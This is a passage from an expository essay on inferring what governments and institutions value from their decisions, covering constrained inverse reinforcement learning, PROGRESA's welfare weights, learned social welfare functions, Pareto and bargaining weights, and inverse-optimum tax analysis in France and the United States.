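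On 9 December 2025, ministers opened a consultation on taking the power, and the UK government's *NHS patients and British businesses to benefit from historic changes* (2026) dates the new approach to 31 March 2026. Since the government could change the rule in under four months, the rule can't by itself explain decades of inaction by ministers. But the change was politically contentious. *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026), the Department of Health and Social Care's report on the consultation, says that 40% of the written answers on the scope of the power raised concerns about political interference.

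Some options are legal and affordable, but nobody thinks of them. The town council that chose between a northern and a southern clinic may never have discussed a mobile one. In that case, its decision is no evidence that it preferred a building to a mobile clinic. Similarly, NICE appraises the technologies it is directed to appraise, so a treatment may be missing from its recommendations because nobody referred it. An analyst has to be careful with this explanation, since it can excuse almost any decision. A council that repeatedly fails to consider options for the same district may care little about that district.

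### Corner solutions

The condition v / c = 1 + μ holds only if the ministry could have spent a little more or a little less. If it spends nothing on a programme (a corner solution), the analyst learns only that v / c is at most 1 + μ for the first pound. The ministry may have come close to funding the programme or thought it worthless.

Yes-or-no decisions also produce inequalities that bound an institution's cost limit. If NICE decides on cost grounds alone, recommending a medicine at £12,000 per QALY implies that its limit is at least £12,000, and refusing one at £40,000 implies that its limit is below £40,000. A few close decisions can narrow this range considerably, even when a long run of easy approvals has barely narrowed it.

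### What inverse reinforcement learning can recover

*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) studies a decision-maker who must keep certain average costs below a limit. In a clinic version of the paper's simplest example, the council decides each week whether to open on Saturday, and opening is worth 2 points more than staying closed. Under the model of occasional lapses described earlier, with λ = 1, the council would open on 88% of Saturdays. A staffing agreement allows only 75%, so it opens on 75%.

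An analyst who doesn't know about the agreement will infer from the 75% that the gap is about 1.1 points instead of 2. The missing 0.9 is the agreement's multiplier. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, in models like this one, a limit has the same effect on behaviour as subtracting the multiplier times the constrained cost from the reward. An analyst who knows about the agreement avoids this mistake but still can't recover the 2 points, because any gap of 1.1 or more leads to 75% under the agreement. If the agreement ended, the uninformed analyst would wrongly predict that the council would still open on 75% of Saturdays, while the informed one could say only that it would open on at least 75%.

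They also give an example of a corner, using a different model of how the decision-maker spreads its choices. In that model, the decision-maker takes the better action every time when the gap is 2 points, and would do the same for any gap of 1 or more.

To predict behaviour under every possible limit, and under slightly different transitions, the analyst must know the reward up to a constant. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the analyst can identify it this precisely if it depends on known features whose effects neither shaping nor the limit can reproduce. Suppose the council cares only about the number of patients. Half of all Saturdays would bring 40 patients and half would bring 20, whatever the council does. With a limit of 70%, it opens on 90% of busy Saturdays and 50% of quiet ones. These frequencies imply a gap of 2.2 points on busy Saturdays and zero on quiet ones.

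The limit weighs equally on every Saturday, so the difference between quiet and busy Saturdays must come from the 20 extra patients, who are worth 2.2 points. The 20 patients on a quiet Saturday must also be worth 2.2 points, and the limit's multiplier must be 2.2 to cancel them. Without the limit, the council would open on 90% of quiet Saturdays and 99% of busy ones. This assumes that the council cares only about patients. A council that faced no limit but disliked opening on Saturdays by 2.2 points would produce the same record.

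Other methods try to find constraints that the analyst doesn't know. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) infers them from behaviour whose objective is known. If a competent driver who wants the shortest route takes a longer one, something must rule out the shorter one. By the same reasoning, if the ministry refused B and approved C, that would be evidence that B was impossible, perhaps for lack of surgeons. This inference would be wrong if the ministry simply cared less about B's patients.

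A more cautious method in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) searches for all combinations of constraints and multipliers that fit the behaviour. It treats an option as ruled out only if every combination rules it out. A limit can also be hard to distinguish from a dislike. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (2024) notes that a multiplier can be read as the average penalty for breaking a constraint. For example, a city that never exceeds a pollution limit may be obeying the law or may want clean air.

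According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), most of these methods assume that the analyst knows the reward. The method in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) doesn't need the reward because it learns only what is allowed. If a council spent £6 million on schools and £2 million on roads one year, and the reverse the next, it could presumably have spent £4 million on each. This assumes that the limits stayed the same and that a mixture of two permitted plans is also permitted. Such inferences help to map the feasible set but don't show which plan the council prefers.

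A constraint that fits the data perfectly may still be the wrong one. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that methods for learning constraints from behaviour can recover the situations from which failure is unavoidable, rather than the failures themselves. A finance ministry might keep debt below 80% of GDP because it thinks default would be inevitable above that level. An analyst who learnt 80% as the limit would be surprised when the ministry borrowed past it after growth improved.

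Methods published in 2026 still need assumptions. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) aims to learn constraints without trying forbidden actions, which would suit institutions, since nobody can ask a government to break its own laws as an experiment. But the method needs examples from someone who maximises a reward within the constraint. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) narrows the possible rewards partly by penalising those that make untried actions look best, though many rewards may remain. That penalty could mislead when the method is applied to an institution. If the law forbade Sunday opening, for example, the method would treat the lack of Sunday opening as evidence that the council didn't want it.

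### Evidence that narrows the candidates

Lists of rejected options and their costs can reveal relative values even when nobody knows how tight the budget was. Suppose the ministry funds a project for elderly patients at £30,000 per life-year and refuses one for children at £20,000. Both projects compete for the same money, so μ is the same for both and cancels out. If officials believed the cost estimates and could have chosen either project, the ministry must value a life-year for the elderly patients at least 1.5 times as much as one for the children. The comparison fails if, for example, the children's project needed surgeons whom the ministry couldn't hire.

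Windfalls and budget cuts show which projects lacked only money and which the ministry gives up first. If the budget rises from £20 million to £30 million and the ministry adds C, lack of money was probably the obstacle. If it adds D instead, it must value D's life-years at least twice as much as C's. These inferences assume that only the budget changed. That may be true after an unexpected oil discovery, but not after voters approve a tax because they have come to care more about health. It isn't true of the medicines deal, in which spending, the threshold and the government's trade aims changed together. Cuts are also harder to interpret, because a ministry may drop a valuable project when the contracts for a worse one are expensive to break.

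New technology can change costs without changing aims. Suppose a new manufacturing process cuts the cost of D from £40,000 to £15,000 per life-year. A ministry with £30 million that only counts life-years should now replace C with D. If it keeps C even though it could switch freely, it must value a life-year from D at no more than three-quarters of a life-year from C. This inference assumes that officials knew about the new cost and that the invention didn't also change who had influence over them.

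A new way to send money would provide a similar test of why the government subsidizes bread. If the government becomes able to pay poor households through their phones and replaces the subsidy with cash, it was probably using bread to reach the poor. If it keeps the subsidy, it may care about what people eat, but it may also doubt that the payments will arrive or fear a riot over the price of bread.

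## When the effects on each person are measured

A randomised trial can show how much different people gain from a policy. Björkegren and colleagues use such trials to ask whether officials put a group first because it gains more or because they favour it.

### From a ranking to a set of weights

Their method applies to programmes that rank households and help those at the top first. In the model, the value of helping household *i* is:

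ΔSᵢ = w(xᵢ) · (Σⱼ βⱼ Δvᵢⱼ + α)

- Δvᵢⱼ is the household's gain on outcome *j*, such as consumption or children's health.
- βⱼ is the value of one unit of that outcome.
- α is the value of giving the household the benefit at all, whatever effect it has.
- w(xᵢ) is the welfare weight, which depends on characteristics of the household, xᵢ, such as its income.

Households with a higher ΔS should come higher in the ranking, apart from random errors.

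The analyst first estimates how much households gain from the programme. Nobody can observe the same household both with and without it, so the analyst compares households in places that randomly received the programme early with similar households in places that had to wait. Repeating the comparison for different kinds of household gives a predicted gain for each kind.

The second step is to find the weights that best reproduce the ranking. For any set of weights, the analyst can use the model to calculate the probability that the top household comes first among all of them, then that the second household comes first among those that remain, and so on to the bottom. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole ranking, and the analyst chooses the weights that maximize it. Only relative values matter, so Björkegren and colleagues fix α at 1.

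### Mexico's cash transfers

PROGRESA, the Mexican anti-poverty programme, paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month, then worth about $20, if they kept up regular doctor's visits or school attendance. Officials ranked the households in poor villages by a poverty score. Of the 506 villages in the evaluation, 320 chosen at random joined the programme in 1998 and the other 186 joined in 2000.

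In the version that the *Review of Economic Studies* accepted in 2025, Björkegren and colleagues study the ranking of 7,767 households that had at least one child aged 5 or under and at least one aged 6 to 16. They look at consumption per person, sick days among the younger children and missed school days among the older ones. On average, the programme raised consumption by about 16% and cut sick days by 0.17 per child a month, but had almost no effect on missed school days. Consumption rose more in indigenous households than in others.

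If every household had gained equally, the ranking would imply that indigenous households had a welfare weight 1.83 times that of otherwise similar households. Björkegren and colleagues use natural logarithms, in which this is 0.606. Once they account for the measured gains, the figure becomes −0.174, a weight about 16% lower than that of other households. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.225 to −0.042, or from 20% to 4% lower.

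The sign changes because indigenous households gained so much more. Björkegren and colleagues calculate that a ranking based on the same valuation of outcomes, but with equal welfare weights for all households, would have put indigenous households ahead by 199 log points. The actual ranking put them ahead by only 61, and the model accounts for this smaller lead by giving them a lower welfare weight.

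The other implied weights favour poorer, larger and less educated households. A household whose head had finished middle school gets less than half the weight of one whose head had not.

The model also estimates how much the programme valued each outcome, but interpreting these estimates requires taking into account that households choose how to spend their money. A household that spends its money as well as it can by its own standards gets about the same value from the last peso it spends on food as from the last peso it saves. If officials trusted that judgement, they would have no reason to prefer households that consume more of the transfer, and β for consumption would be zero. The estimate is 6.07, clearly above zero, so Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the ranking is paternalistic because it gives consumption more weight than the households themselves do. In a summary for policymakers,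 they suggest that the programme's designers may have worried that parents were spending too little on their children.

In their 2023 survey of Mexican residents, Björkegren and colleagues asked 429 people to choose between payments to different households, and varied the amounts until respondents switched. The median respondent valued 100 pesos for an indigenous household as much as 107 pesos for another household, which gives the indigenous household a weight about 7% higher. Residents also put more weight on children's health than the ranking implied. A programme that followed their answers would have put indigenous households ahead by 229 log points, nearly four times the actual lead.

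### Why the measured gains are not enough

Measuring the gains isn't enough to distinguish their influence on the ranking from that of favouritism. An analyst could always set every β to zero, which assumes that officials ignored the gains, and explain the whole ranking with welfare weights.

The invented example below has four kinds of household. Some are indigenous and some have a grandparent living with them, and both features affect how much a household gains. For simplicity, the analyst can see the score, ΔS, that officials gave each kind of household. The last three columns show the welfare weights that would produce those scores for different values of β.

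| Household | Gain in log consumption | Score | Weight if β = 0 | Weight if β = 2 | Weight if β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other, no grandparent | 0.10 | 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Other, with grandparent | 0.20 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.43 | 1.00 |
| Indigenous, no grandparent | 0.30 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| Indigenous, with grandparent | 0.40 | 2.4 | 2.40 | 1.33 | 0.80 |

All three sets of weights reproduce the scores exactly. With β at zero, officials favour indigenous households, but with β at 5, they give those households 20% less weight than others. Even though the trial in this example measured the gains perfectly, the analyst can't tell whether officials gave indigenous households more or less weight than others.

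The analyst needs an exclusion restriction, as Rambachan did for the New York judges. Suppose that a grandparent at home changes how much a household gains but not how much officials care about that household. Two households that differ only in whether a grandparent lives there then have the same welfare weight, so their scores can differ only because their gains do. Among the non-indigenous households, an extra gain of 0.10 raises the score from 1.5 to 2.0, so β must be 5. The analyst can then use β to calculate the weight on indigenous households.

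If the restriction is false, the answer can be badly wrong. Officials might favour households that look after a grandparent. With β at 2, they would give such households 14% more weight among non-indigenous families and 7% more among indigenous ones. Among households without a grandparent, indigenous and non-indigenous families would have equal weight. An analyst who assumed that grandparents didn't matter would mistake this modest preference for a 20% penalty on indigenous families.

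For PROGRESA, Björkegren and colleagues let the welfare weights depend on income, household size, and the head's age, education and indigenous status. They let the gains also depend on other characteristics, including detailed counts of household members, such as women aged 20 to 34 and men aged 55 or over. They argue that officials were unlikely to care more about a child because of the mix of men and women at home.

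### Does the restriction hold in Mexico?

The restriction requires that officials had no feelings about the number of young women in a household, and that this number had no other influence on the ranking. The first requirement is easy to believe, but the case for the second is weaker. To build the poverty score, officials classified households as poor or not poor by income, then found a formula that approximated this classification from characteristics including household structure, occupation and housing materials. Household structure therefore affected a household's rank because it helped to predict poverty, whether or not it also predicted gains.

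Björkegren and colleagues recognise the general problem. They imagine an official who cares only about how needy a household is, in ways that the data don't fully record. If needier households also spend more of a grant on food, the estimates may imply that the official values food consumption and treats all households equally. This could also explain the high β for consumption in Mexico, and therefore the finding of paternalism.

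The scores in the invented example allow a partial test of the restriction. The two indigenous rows also imply a β of 5. A different number would have shown that some assumption was wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the assumptions are right, because officials who favoured grandparents in both groups could push both estimates in the same direction. An analyst can also change the list of characteristics that may affect the weights and see whether the results change. When Björkegren and colleagues did this, almost all of their conclusions stayed the same.

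The negative weight on indigenous households became positive in some of the other checks. Measuring consumption in pesos instead of logarithms made it positive. Using only the list of who was eligible, instead of the full ranking, also made it positive, though close to zero. So did fixing the values of the outcomes in advance to avoid the exclusion restriction. In most of these checks, the weight was still well below what the raw ranking suggests. The evidence therefore supports the claim that larger gains explain much of indigenous families' priority, but it is too inconsistent to show that the programme put them at a disadvantage.

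### How the result changed between versions

Earlier drafts of the paper show how much the inferred welfare weights depend on the estimated gains. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2021), in *(Machine) Learning what Policymakers Value*, measured consumption in pesos and ranked 13,438 households, including those without children in the relevant age groups. They estimated that indigenous households gained less than others, so they inferred a higher welfare weight on them, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero.

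A year later, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, measured consumption in logarithms and kept only 6,642 households with children of both ages. Indigenous households now gained more, and their implied weight was about 12% lower than that of others. Several things changed between the two drafts, so it is unclear what caused the reversal, but the choice between pesos and logarithms alone can have a large effect.

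Suppose the transfer raises consumption by 20 pesos per person in two households, one starting at 100 pesos and the other at 200. Their gains are equal in pesos, but in logarithms the poorer household gains almost twice as much (0.18 against 0.10). If officials put the poorer household first, an analyst who measures gains in pesos will say that they favour the poor, while one who uses logarithms can say that they value both households equally and the poorer one gains more. Björkegren and colleagues show this algebraically. If an extra peso is worth less to richer households and the analyst ignores this, the welfare weights will include the difference. The trial can't settle which measure is right because it measured how many pesos people consumed, not what those pesos were worth to them.

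The 2025 version differs from the 2022 one in several ways:

- The main estimates of the gains come from ordinary regression instead of a machine-learning method called causal forests, though the results are similar with either.
- Björkegren and colleagues now state the exclusion restriction openly. The 2022 draft let more characteristics affect the gains than the weights, but did not explain that the inference depends on this.
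- A survey of residents from 2023 replaces one from 2021. The earlier respondents had shown no clear preference for or against indigenous households, so the mismatch between residents and the programme appeared only with the new survey.
- The abstract is more cautious. In 2022 it stated that indigenous households received a lower welfare weight. The published abstract by Björkegren and colleagues claims only that the programme did not give them a higher one.

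### What a trial leaves out

The method assumes that any outcome the analyst leaves out either didn't change or didn't matter to officials. Families may have invested part of the money, for example, and Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge that a government might value such long-term investments. If indigenous families invested less of the transfer than others, a government that cared about investment would have had reason to rank them lower than their consumption gains alone would imply. Because the model leaves out investment, its estimate of the welfare weight on indigenous families would then be too low.

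An analysis can also mislead if it leaves out a characteristic that officials used. Björkegren and colleagues give the example of a racially biased policy. If the analyst doesn't let the weights vary by race, the bias may appear as a preference about income, because income and race are correlated.

Finally, officials may have expected different gains from those the researchers estimated. PROGRESA's officials can't have used the trial's estimates, because they ranked the households before the trial had produced any. They may have had a rough sense of who would benefit, or simply have been looking for the poorest families. The implied weights are therefore those of an as-if objective, one that would reproduce the ranking if officials had known the gains. Björkegren and colleagues accept this. The method is much easier to defend as a check on a proposed policy than as evidence of what officials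 wanted in 1997, because today's officials can look at the estimated gains before they decide.

### Learning how an official trades off people's well-being

Computer scientists have studied a version of the problem in which the analyst knows how well off each option would leave everyone. In *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) ask how many past decisions an analyst would need to see to learn an official's objective. One of their examples is American health officials' decisions during the Covid-19 pandemic, such as closing schools, which protected medically vulnerable people but left pupils and parents worse off. The researchers assume that the officials acted in the public interest and roughly maximised some social objective.

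They also assume that this objective is a weighted power mean. If *uᵢ* is person *i*'s utility, or level of well-being, and the weights *wᵢ* add up to one, the value of an option is:

M = (Σᵢ wᵢ uᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

The number *p* describes how the official trades one person's well-being against another's. Suppose Ana and Ben have equal weights, and an option gives Ana a utility of 9 and Ben a utility of 1.

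- At *p* = 1, M is the average, so the option is worth 5. An official with this objective cares only about the total.
- As *p* approaches 0, M approaches the product of the utilities, each raised to the power of its weight. The option is worth √9 × √1 = 3.
- As *p* approaches minus infinity, M approaches the utility of the worst-off person, so the option is worth 1.

A second option gives both people 4, so it is worth 4 whatever *p* is. An official who only adds up utilities prefers the first option, and one who cares only about the worst-off person prefers the second. The two options are worth the same at *p* = 0.5, so an official who picks the second must have a *p* of 0.5 or less.

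The analyst may have the official's numerical score for each option, or may see only which of two options the official preferred, which is closer to what an institutional record contains. Pardeshi and colleagues prove that power means are learnable from both kinds of data, meaning that the number of examples needed for a given accuracy stays manageable as the number of people increases. If the analyst knows the weights, the number needed doesn't depend on the population when the data are scores, and grows only with the logarithm of the population when the data are pairwise choices. If the analyst has to learn the weights too, it grows slightly faster than the population.

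Mistakes in the record increase the number of examples needed but don't make learning impossible. If a fraction ρ of the recorded choices are reversed at random, the number needed rises in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ρ)². With a quarter of the choices reversed, the analyst needs about four times as many examples.

These results guarantee that, with enough examples, the learned power mean will predict new choices of the same kind almost as well as the best power mean could, but not that it correctly describes the official's values. If no power mean describes the official well, even the best one may predict badly. And if one option is better for everybody in every recorded choice, every value of *p* predicts those choices perfectly, so the analyst learns nothing about *p*.

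Pardeshi and colleagues tested their algorithm with data from a non-profit organisation that delivers donated food. Earlier researchers had estimated how 18 people involved in the work, including donors, volunteers and staff, would rate hundreds of possible recipients. Pardeshi and colleagues picked a value of *p* and a set of weights, used them with these ratings to simulate noisy decisions, and checked whether the algorithm could recover the *p* and weights. When the algorithm learned from numerical scores, its estimate of *p* got closer to the true value with more data and less noise. When it learned from pairwise choices and the true *p* was −1.62, its estimates varied more, possibly because changing a negative *p* has little effect on how well the model fits. The test shows that the algorithm can work when the official maximises a power mean and the analyst has the right utilities. Because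 the decisions were simulated, it doesn't show what the organisation's staff were trying to achieve.

### When the utilities are wrong

Pardeshi and colleagues admit that estimated utilities are not completely accurate, and leave the problem to future work. A small example shows that these errors can be serious. Suppose again that the official chooses the option that gives Ana and Ben 4 each, but the analyst may have mismeasured what the other option would have given them.

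| Utilities in the rejected option | Values of *p* that fit the choice |
|---|---|
| Ana 9, Ben 1 | 0.5 or less |
| Ana 6, Ben 1 | about 1.56 or less |
| Ana 9, Ben 2 | about −0.21 or less |

If Ana would really have got 6, the equal option has the higher total, 8 against 7, and an official who only adds up utilities would choose it. But an analyst who thinks Ana would have got 9 will conclude that the official gave up some of the total for equality.

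A longer record won't correct such an error if the analyst always makes it the same way. Suppose people's utility is the square root of their income, and the official simply adds up utilities. An analyst who uses income as the measure of utility will find that a power mean with *p* = 0.5 fits every choice, because adding up square roots ranks the options in the same order. After a million decisions, the analyst would be very confident that the official dislikes inequality between people's utilities, although the official is indifferent to it. More generally, if utility is income raised to the power *k*, the analyst can learn only the product of *k* and *p* from pairwise choices. The choice between pesos and logarithms in Mexico poses the same difficulty. To resolve it, the analyst needs separate evidence of how much extra money improves people's lives.

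The weights are ambiguous too. Pardeshi and colleagues describe a person's weight as their impact on the decision, and say that equal weights are natural when everyone has an equal say. Such a weight combines how much the official values Ana's well-being with how much influence she has, as it does in the clinic formula.

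## Why a bargain can look like a shared objective

Pardeshi and colleagues fit their weights to an official trying to serve the public. Weights of the same kind can also fit a deal between parties who care only about themselves. If no other deal would make one party better off without making another worse off, an analyst can nearly always find a weighted sum of the parties' well-being that the deal maximises.

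### Why efficient deals have weights

Suppose farmers and townspeople are negotiating a budget. Each budget they could agree on is a point on a graph, with the farmers' well-being on the horizontal axis and the townspeople's on the vertical axis. These points fill a region. A budget is efficient if no other budget would make one group better off without making the other worse off. The efficient budgets lie along the region's upper right-hand edge, which economists call the Pareto frontier.

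If the region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, the frontier has no dents. For any point on the frontier, the points that are better for both groups lie above and to the right, outside the region, so you can draw a straight line through the chosen point that separates the region from the better points. The slope of this line gives the weights. If the line falls two units for each unit to the right, the farmers' well-being counts twice as much as the townspeople's. Every point on the line has the same weighted total, and every point below it has a lower one, so no budget within reach has a higher total than the chosen one.

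Che, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Pareto Optima*, examine an awkward case in this standard result, where some efficient budgets fit only if one group has a weight of zero. Suppose the farmers already have everything they could get, and the townspeople could still have a park without leaving the farmers worse off. If the townspeople have no weight, the total is the same with or without the park, so the wasteful budget that omits it fits as well as the efficient one that includes it. Che and colleagues solve this by maximising in rounds. The first round keeps the budgets that are best for the farmers, and the second chooses among them by giving everyone a positive weight. They prove that this procedure can reach every efficient outcome and no others.

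The result also depends on the region being convex. Suppose the only three possible budgets give farmers and townspeople 9 and 1, 1 and 9, or 4 and 4. The equal budget is efficient, but no choice of weights makes it the best option. It matches or beats the farmers' favourite only if the farmers have at most three-eighths of the total weight, and it matches or beats the townspeople's favourite only if the farmers have at least five-eighths. If the groups can toss a coin between the two unequal budgets, the region becomes convex. Each group then gets 5 on average, so the equal budget is no longer efficient. The result therefore applies better to money, which people can divide finely, than to a single clinic.

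Efficiency can even make separate decisions look coordinated. Suppose the farmers' party runs the transport ministry and the townspeople's party runs the housing ministry. The last transport project took 2 units of well-being from townspeople and gave farmers 1. The last housing project took 2 units from farmers and gave townspeople 1. If the parties cancelled both projects, each group would be 1 unit better off. An efficient coalition must therefore trade off the two groups' well-being at the same rate in both ministries. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) derives the general rule that parties whose decisions have separate effects must all maximise the same weighted sum to reach an efficient outcome. An outsider who found the same weights in every department might mistake the terms of the coalition for the government's shared values.

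### One split, several explanations

Suppose the farmers get 70 units of a 100-unit budget and the townspeople get 30. Call the farmers' share *x*.

A planner might have chosen this split. If each group's utility is the logarithm of its money, so that extra money matters less the more a group has, a planner with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 maximises:

0.7 ln x + 0.3 ln(100 − x)

At the best split, moving a little money either way doesn't change the total, so 0.7/x = 0.3/(100 − x), which gives x = 70.

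The groups might instead have bargained. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed that two bargainers will agree on the split that maximises the product of their gains over their fallback payoffs, meaning what each gets if the talks fail. In the general version, each gain is raised to the power of that party's bargaining power. If a unit of money is always worth the same to each group, they maximise:

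(x − d₁)^θ₁ · (100 − x − d₂)^θ₂

Here d₁ and d₂ are the fallbacks, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the two groups' bargaining power. With power of 0.7 and 0.3 and fallbacks of zero, this becomes x^0.7 · (100 − x)^0.3. Its logarithm is what the planner maximises, so the answer is again 70.

If the groups instead have equal power, but the farmers could get 40 without a deal and the townspeople nothing, they maximise (x − 40)(100 − x). This requires x − 40 = 100 − x, so x is again 70. Each group gets its fallback plus half of the remaining 60.

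A planner who gives both groups equal weight, but thinks farmers need 40 units before extra money does them any good, also matches this last bargain. This planner maximises ln(x − 40) + ln(100 − x).

| Explanation | Split of 100 | Split of 200 | Split of 100 without a fallback for farmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 | 70 / 30 | 140 / 60 | 70 / 30 |
| Bargain with power of 0.7 and 0.3, no fallbacks | 70 / 30 | 140 / 60 | 70 / 30 |
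| Bargain with equal power, farmers' fallback of 40 | 70 / 30 | 120 / 80 | 50 / 50 |
| Planner with equal weights who thinks farmers need 40 | 70 / 30 | 120 / 80 | 70 / 30 |

Suppose the farmers' fallback was to sell abroad, and the foreign market closes. If they owed their larger share to that fallback, they should now get only 50. Under the other explanations they should still get 70, provided that losing the market doesn't change what a planner thinks they need. But the top two rows agree in every column because the planner and the bargainers are maximising the same thing, so an analyst would need to see the bargainers' power change to tell them apart.

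The weights also depend on how the analyst measures utility. With square roots instead of logarithms, the planner's weights would be about 0.60 and 0.40. If money is always worth the same to both groups, only equal weights fit, and they fit every possible split. For this reason, Chiappori and Ekeland (2005) warn in *The Micro Economics of Group Behavior* that a larger weight does not necessarily mean more power.

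Chiappori and Donni (2006), in *Learning from a Piece of Pie*, prove that when the fallbacks are unknown, any efficient split fits the theory of Nash bargaining, whatever the parties' utilities, so the theory excludes almost nothing. An analyst can explain a 70/30 split, for example, by supposing that the farmers' fallback was 70 and the townspeople's was 30, which makes it the only deal that both would accept. The same reasoning applies to any theory in which nobody accepts less than their fallback. Knowing the fallbacks helps, but the analyst still needs the utilities. With equal power and a fallback of 40 for the farmers, they would get about 68 units instead of 70 if their utility were the square root of their money.

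To make the theory testable, Chiappori and Donni add two assumptions. Fallbacks must not depend on the size of the budget, and each party must have some circumstance that affects only its own utility or fallback. Both parties should then gain when the budget grows, for example, and their shares should meet stricter conditions on how they respond to each party's circumstances. But they note that those stricter conditions also hold if someone chooses the shares to maximize the sum of the parties' utilities, so a record that passed would not show that anyone had bargained. The published version, *Learning from a Piece of Pie* (Chiappori, Donni and Komunjer, 2012), finds that stronger assumptions let an analyst recover the parties' utilities too, but only if the analyst first accepts the theory of Nash bargaining.

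### Weights from markets and elections

A market can produce the same weights without anyone choosing a split. Suppose the farmers own 70 units and the townspeople own 30, with no redistribution. Under standard assumptions, a competitive market is efficient, so its outcome also has weights. The economist Takashi Negishi showed in 1960 that each person's weight is one divided by the value they get from an extra unit of money. With logarithmic utilities, an extra unit is worth 1/70 to the farmers and 1/30 to the townspeople, so the weights are again 70 to 30.

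Richer people get higher Negishi weights because an extra pound does less for them. An analyst who recovers these weights learns only who owned what. If a government leaves market incomes alone, its record will fit an objective that favours the rich. Its members may think the rich deserve their incomes, or may never have considered changing how income is distributed.

Elections can also produce weights that nobody holds. Coughlin and Nitzan in 1981, and Lindbeck and Weibull in 1987, studied parties that care about votes and can't be certain how anyone will vote. In a simple version of these models, the share of group *i* that votes for party A is:

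½ + sᵢ · [uᵢ(A's budget) − uᵢ(B's budget)]

The number sᵢ measures how readily members of group i switch parties when one offers them more. Party A's total vote is the sum of its votes from every group, so it also depends on each group's size, nᵢ. Party A can't change B's budget, so it gets the most votes by choosing its own budget to maximise Σ nᵢ sᵢ uᵢ. Party B faces the same problem and offers the same budget.

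If there are as many farmers as townspeople, utilities are logarithmic, and the same gain in well-being wins over seven farmers for every three townspeople, both parties will offer the 70/30 split. The farmers get more because more of them are swing voters. If they became as loyal to their parties as the townspeople, both parties would offer 50/50, even though nobody had changed their view of what farmers deserve. Equal weights don't prove impartiality either, since parties that cared only about winning would also act on them if all voters were equally ready to switch. Coughlin and Nitzan assumed that votes respond differently and found that parties act as if they were maximising the product of voters' utilities, which has the same form as Nash's formula. The weights that economists estimate from tariffs and regulation are open to the same range of interpretations.

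### Influence and opinion in France and the United States

Le Grand and colleagues, whose social objective weights people's views of one another by their political influence, try to separate the views from the influence. This is difficult because different combinations of the two can produce the same result. Suppose there are equal numbers of rich and poor people, and each person divides 100 points between the two groups according to how much they think the government should value each group. If the government gives the rich 60 points, everyone might think the rich should get 60. Or the rich could have 80% of the influence and think they should get 70, while the poor think the rich should get 20, which also gives 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20 = 60.

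Le Grand and colleagues first use the inverse-optimum method to estimate the French and American governments' combined weights. They apply it to a model economy with ten levels of productivity, meaning how much people can earn in an hour, which they fit to both countries' taxes, public debt and inequality around 1995 to 2007. After they fix the overall scale of the weights, the tax system supplies only two conditions, too few to determine ten weights, so they assume that the weights follow a smooth curve with three parameters. Choosing the most equal weights that fit gives similar results.

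The American weights on well-being rise with productivity, while the French weights are U-shaped, lowest in the middle. When Le Grand and colleagues convert these weights into the value of an extra unit of money, that value falls as income rises in both countries, except among the top fifth of earners. The value of extra money can therefore follow a similar pattern in two countries whose weights on well-being are very different.

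Le Grand and colleagues also simulate the United States with French weights. The Gini index of wealth, which runs from 0% for perfect equality to 100%, falls from 78% to 63%, below the French figure of 68%. Taxes on labour become much more progressive, while the tax on capital falls from 36% to 9%. They conclude that social preferences are a primary driver of taxes and inequality.

But these "social preferences" also reflect political power. In a July 2024 draft, Le Grand and colleagues acknowledge that the voting process, lobbying and the bargaining power of parties affect their estimated weights, which they call a summary of the outcome of the whole political process. The simulated America could therefore have citizens with French values, or interest groups with as much influence as those in France.

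To go further, they need measures of influence and of opinion. They measure influence by turnout in the 2007 French and 2008 American presidential elections. If one income group is 1.5 times as likely to vote as another, they give its members 1.5 times the political weight. This omits other sources of unequal influence, including donations and who gets represented in office, which Cagé's *Political Inequality* reviews. Le Grand and colleagues considered donations but judged French ones too small for a useful comparison. Turnout also varies for reasons other than influence. *An Empirically-Grounded Theory of Voting Based on Prosocial Motives* (Bernhardt, Bouton and colleagues, 2026) models it as depending partly on how burdensome voting is and how close people expect the result to be. And in the election model above, a group that always votes, but always for the same party, has no influence.

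Le Grand and colleagues' assumption about opinion matters even more. Lacking data on individuals' views, they choose the views closest to self-interest that still produce the estimated weights. They define pure self-interest so that groups with less political weight feel more strongly about their own welfare, by exactly enough to cancel their disadvantage. Unequal turnout alone therefore never tilts the government's weights, and they attribute any tilt to people's views about one another.

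It also gives every group the same pattern of views about the others, stronger or weaker depending on turnout. Le Grand and colleagues report that the American middle class is mostly Libertarian, their term for giving more weight to people who earn more, and that the French middle class is Egalitarian. These results largely follow from the national weights. If poor Americans wanted far more redistribution but lacked the power to get it, this method could not detect it. Surveys asking people in each income group how much weight others should get would separate influence from opinion much better.

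### Changing power and nothing else

Economists who study families face a similar problem. They can see what a couple buys but often not who benefits or who decided. In the collective model, which Pierre-André Chiappori introduced in 1988, the couple may disagree but always reaches an efficient outcome. The couple therefore acts as if it maximised a weighted sum of the partners' utilities. The weights can change with prices, incomes and anything else that affects each partner's bargaining position.

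Chiappori and Ekeland show that, without further assumptions, infinitely many combinations of tastes and weights lead to the same purchases. For goods that the partners share, an analyst can replace each partner's utility with a slightly different mixture of the two utilities, and the couple's choices will still be efficient.

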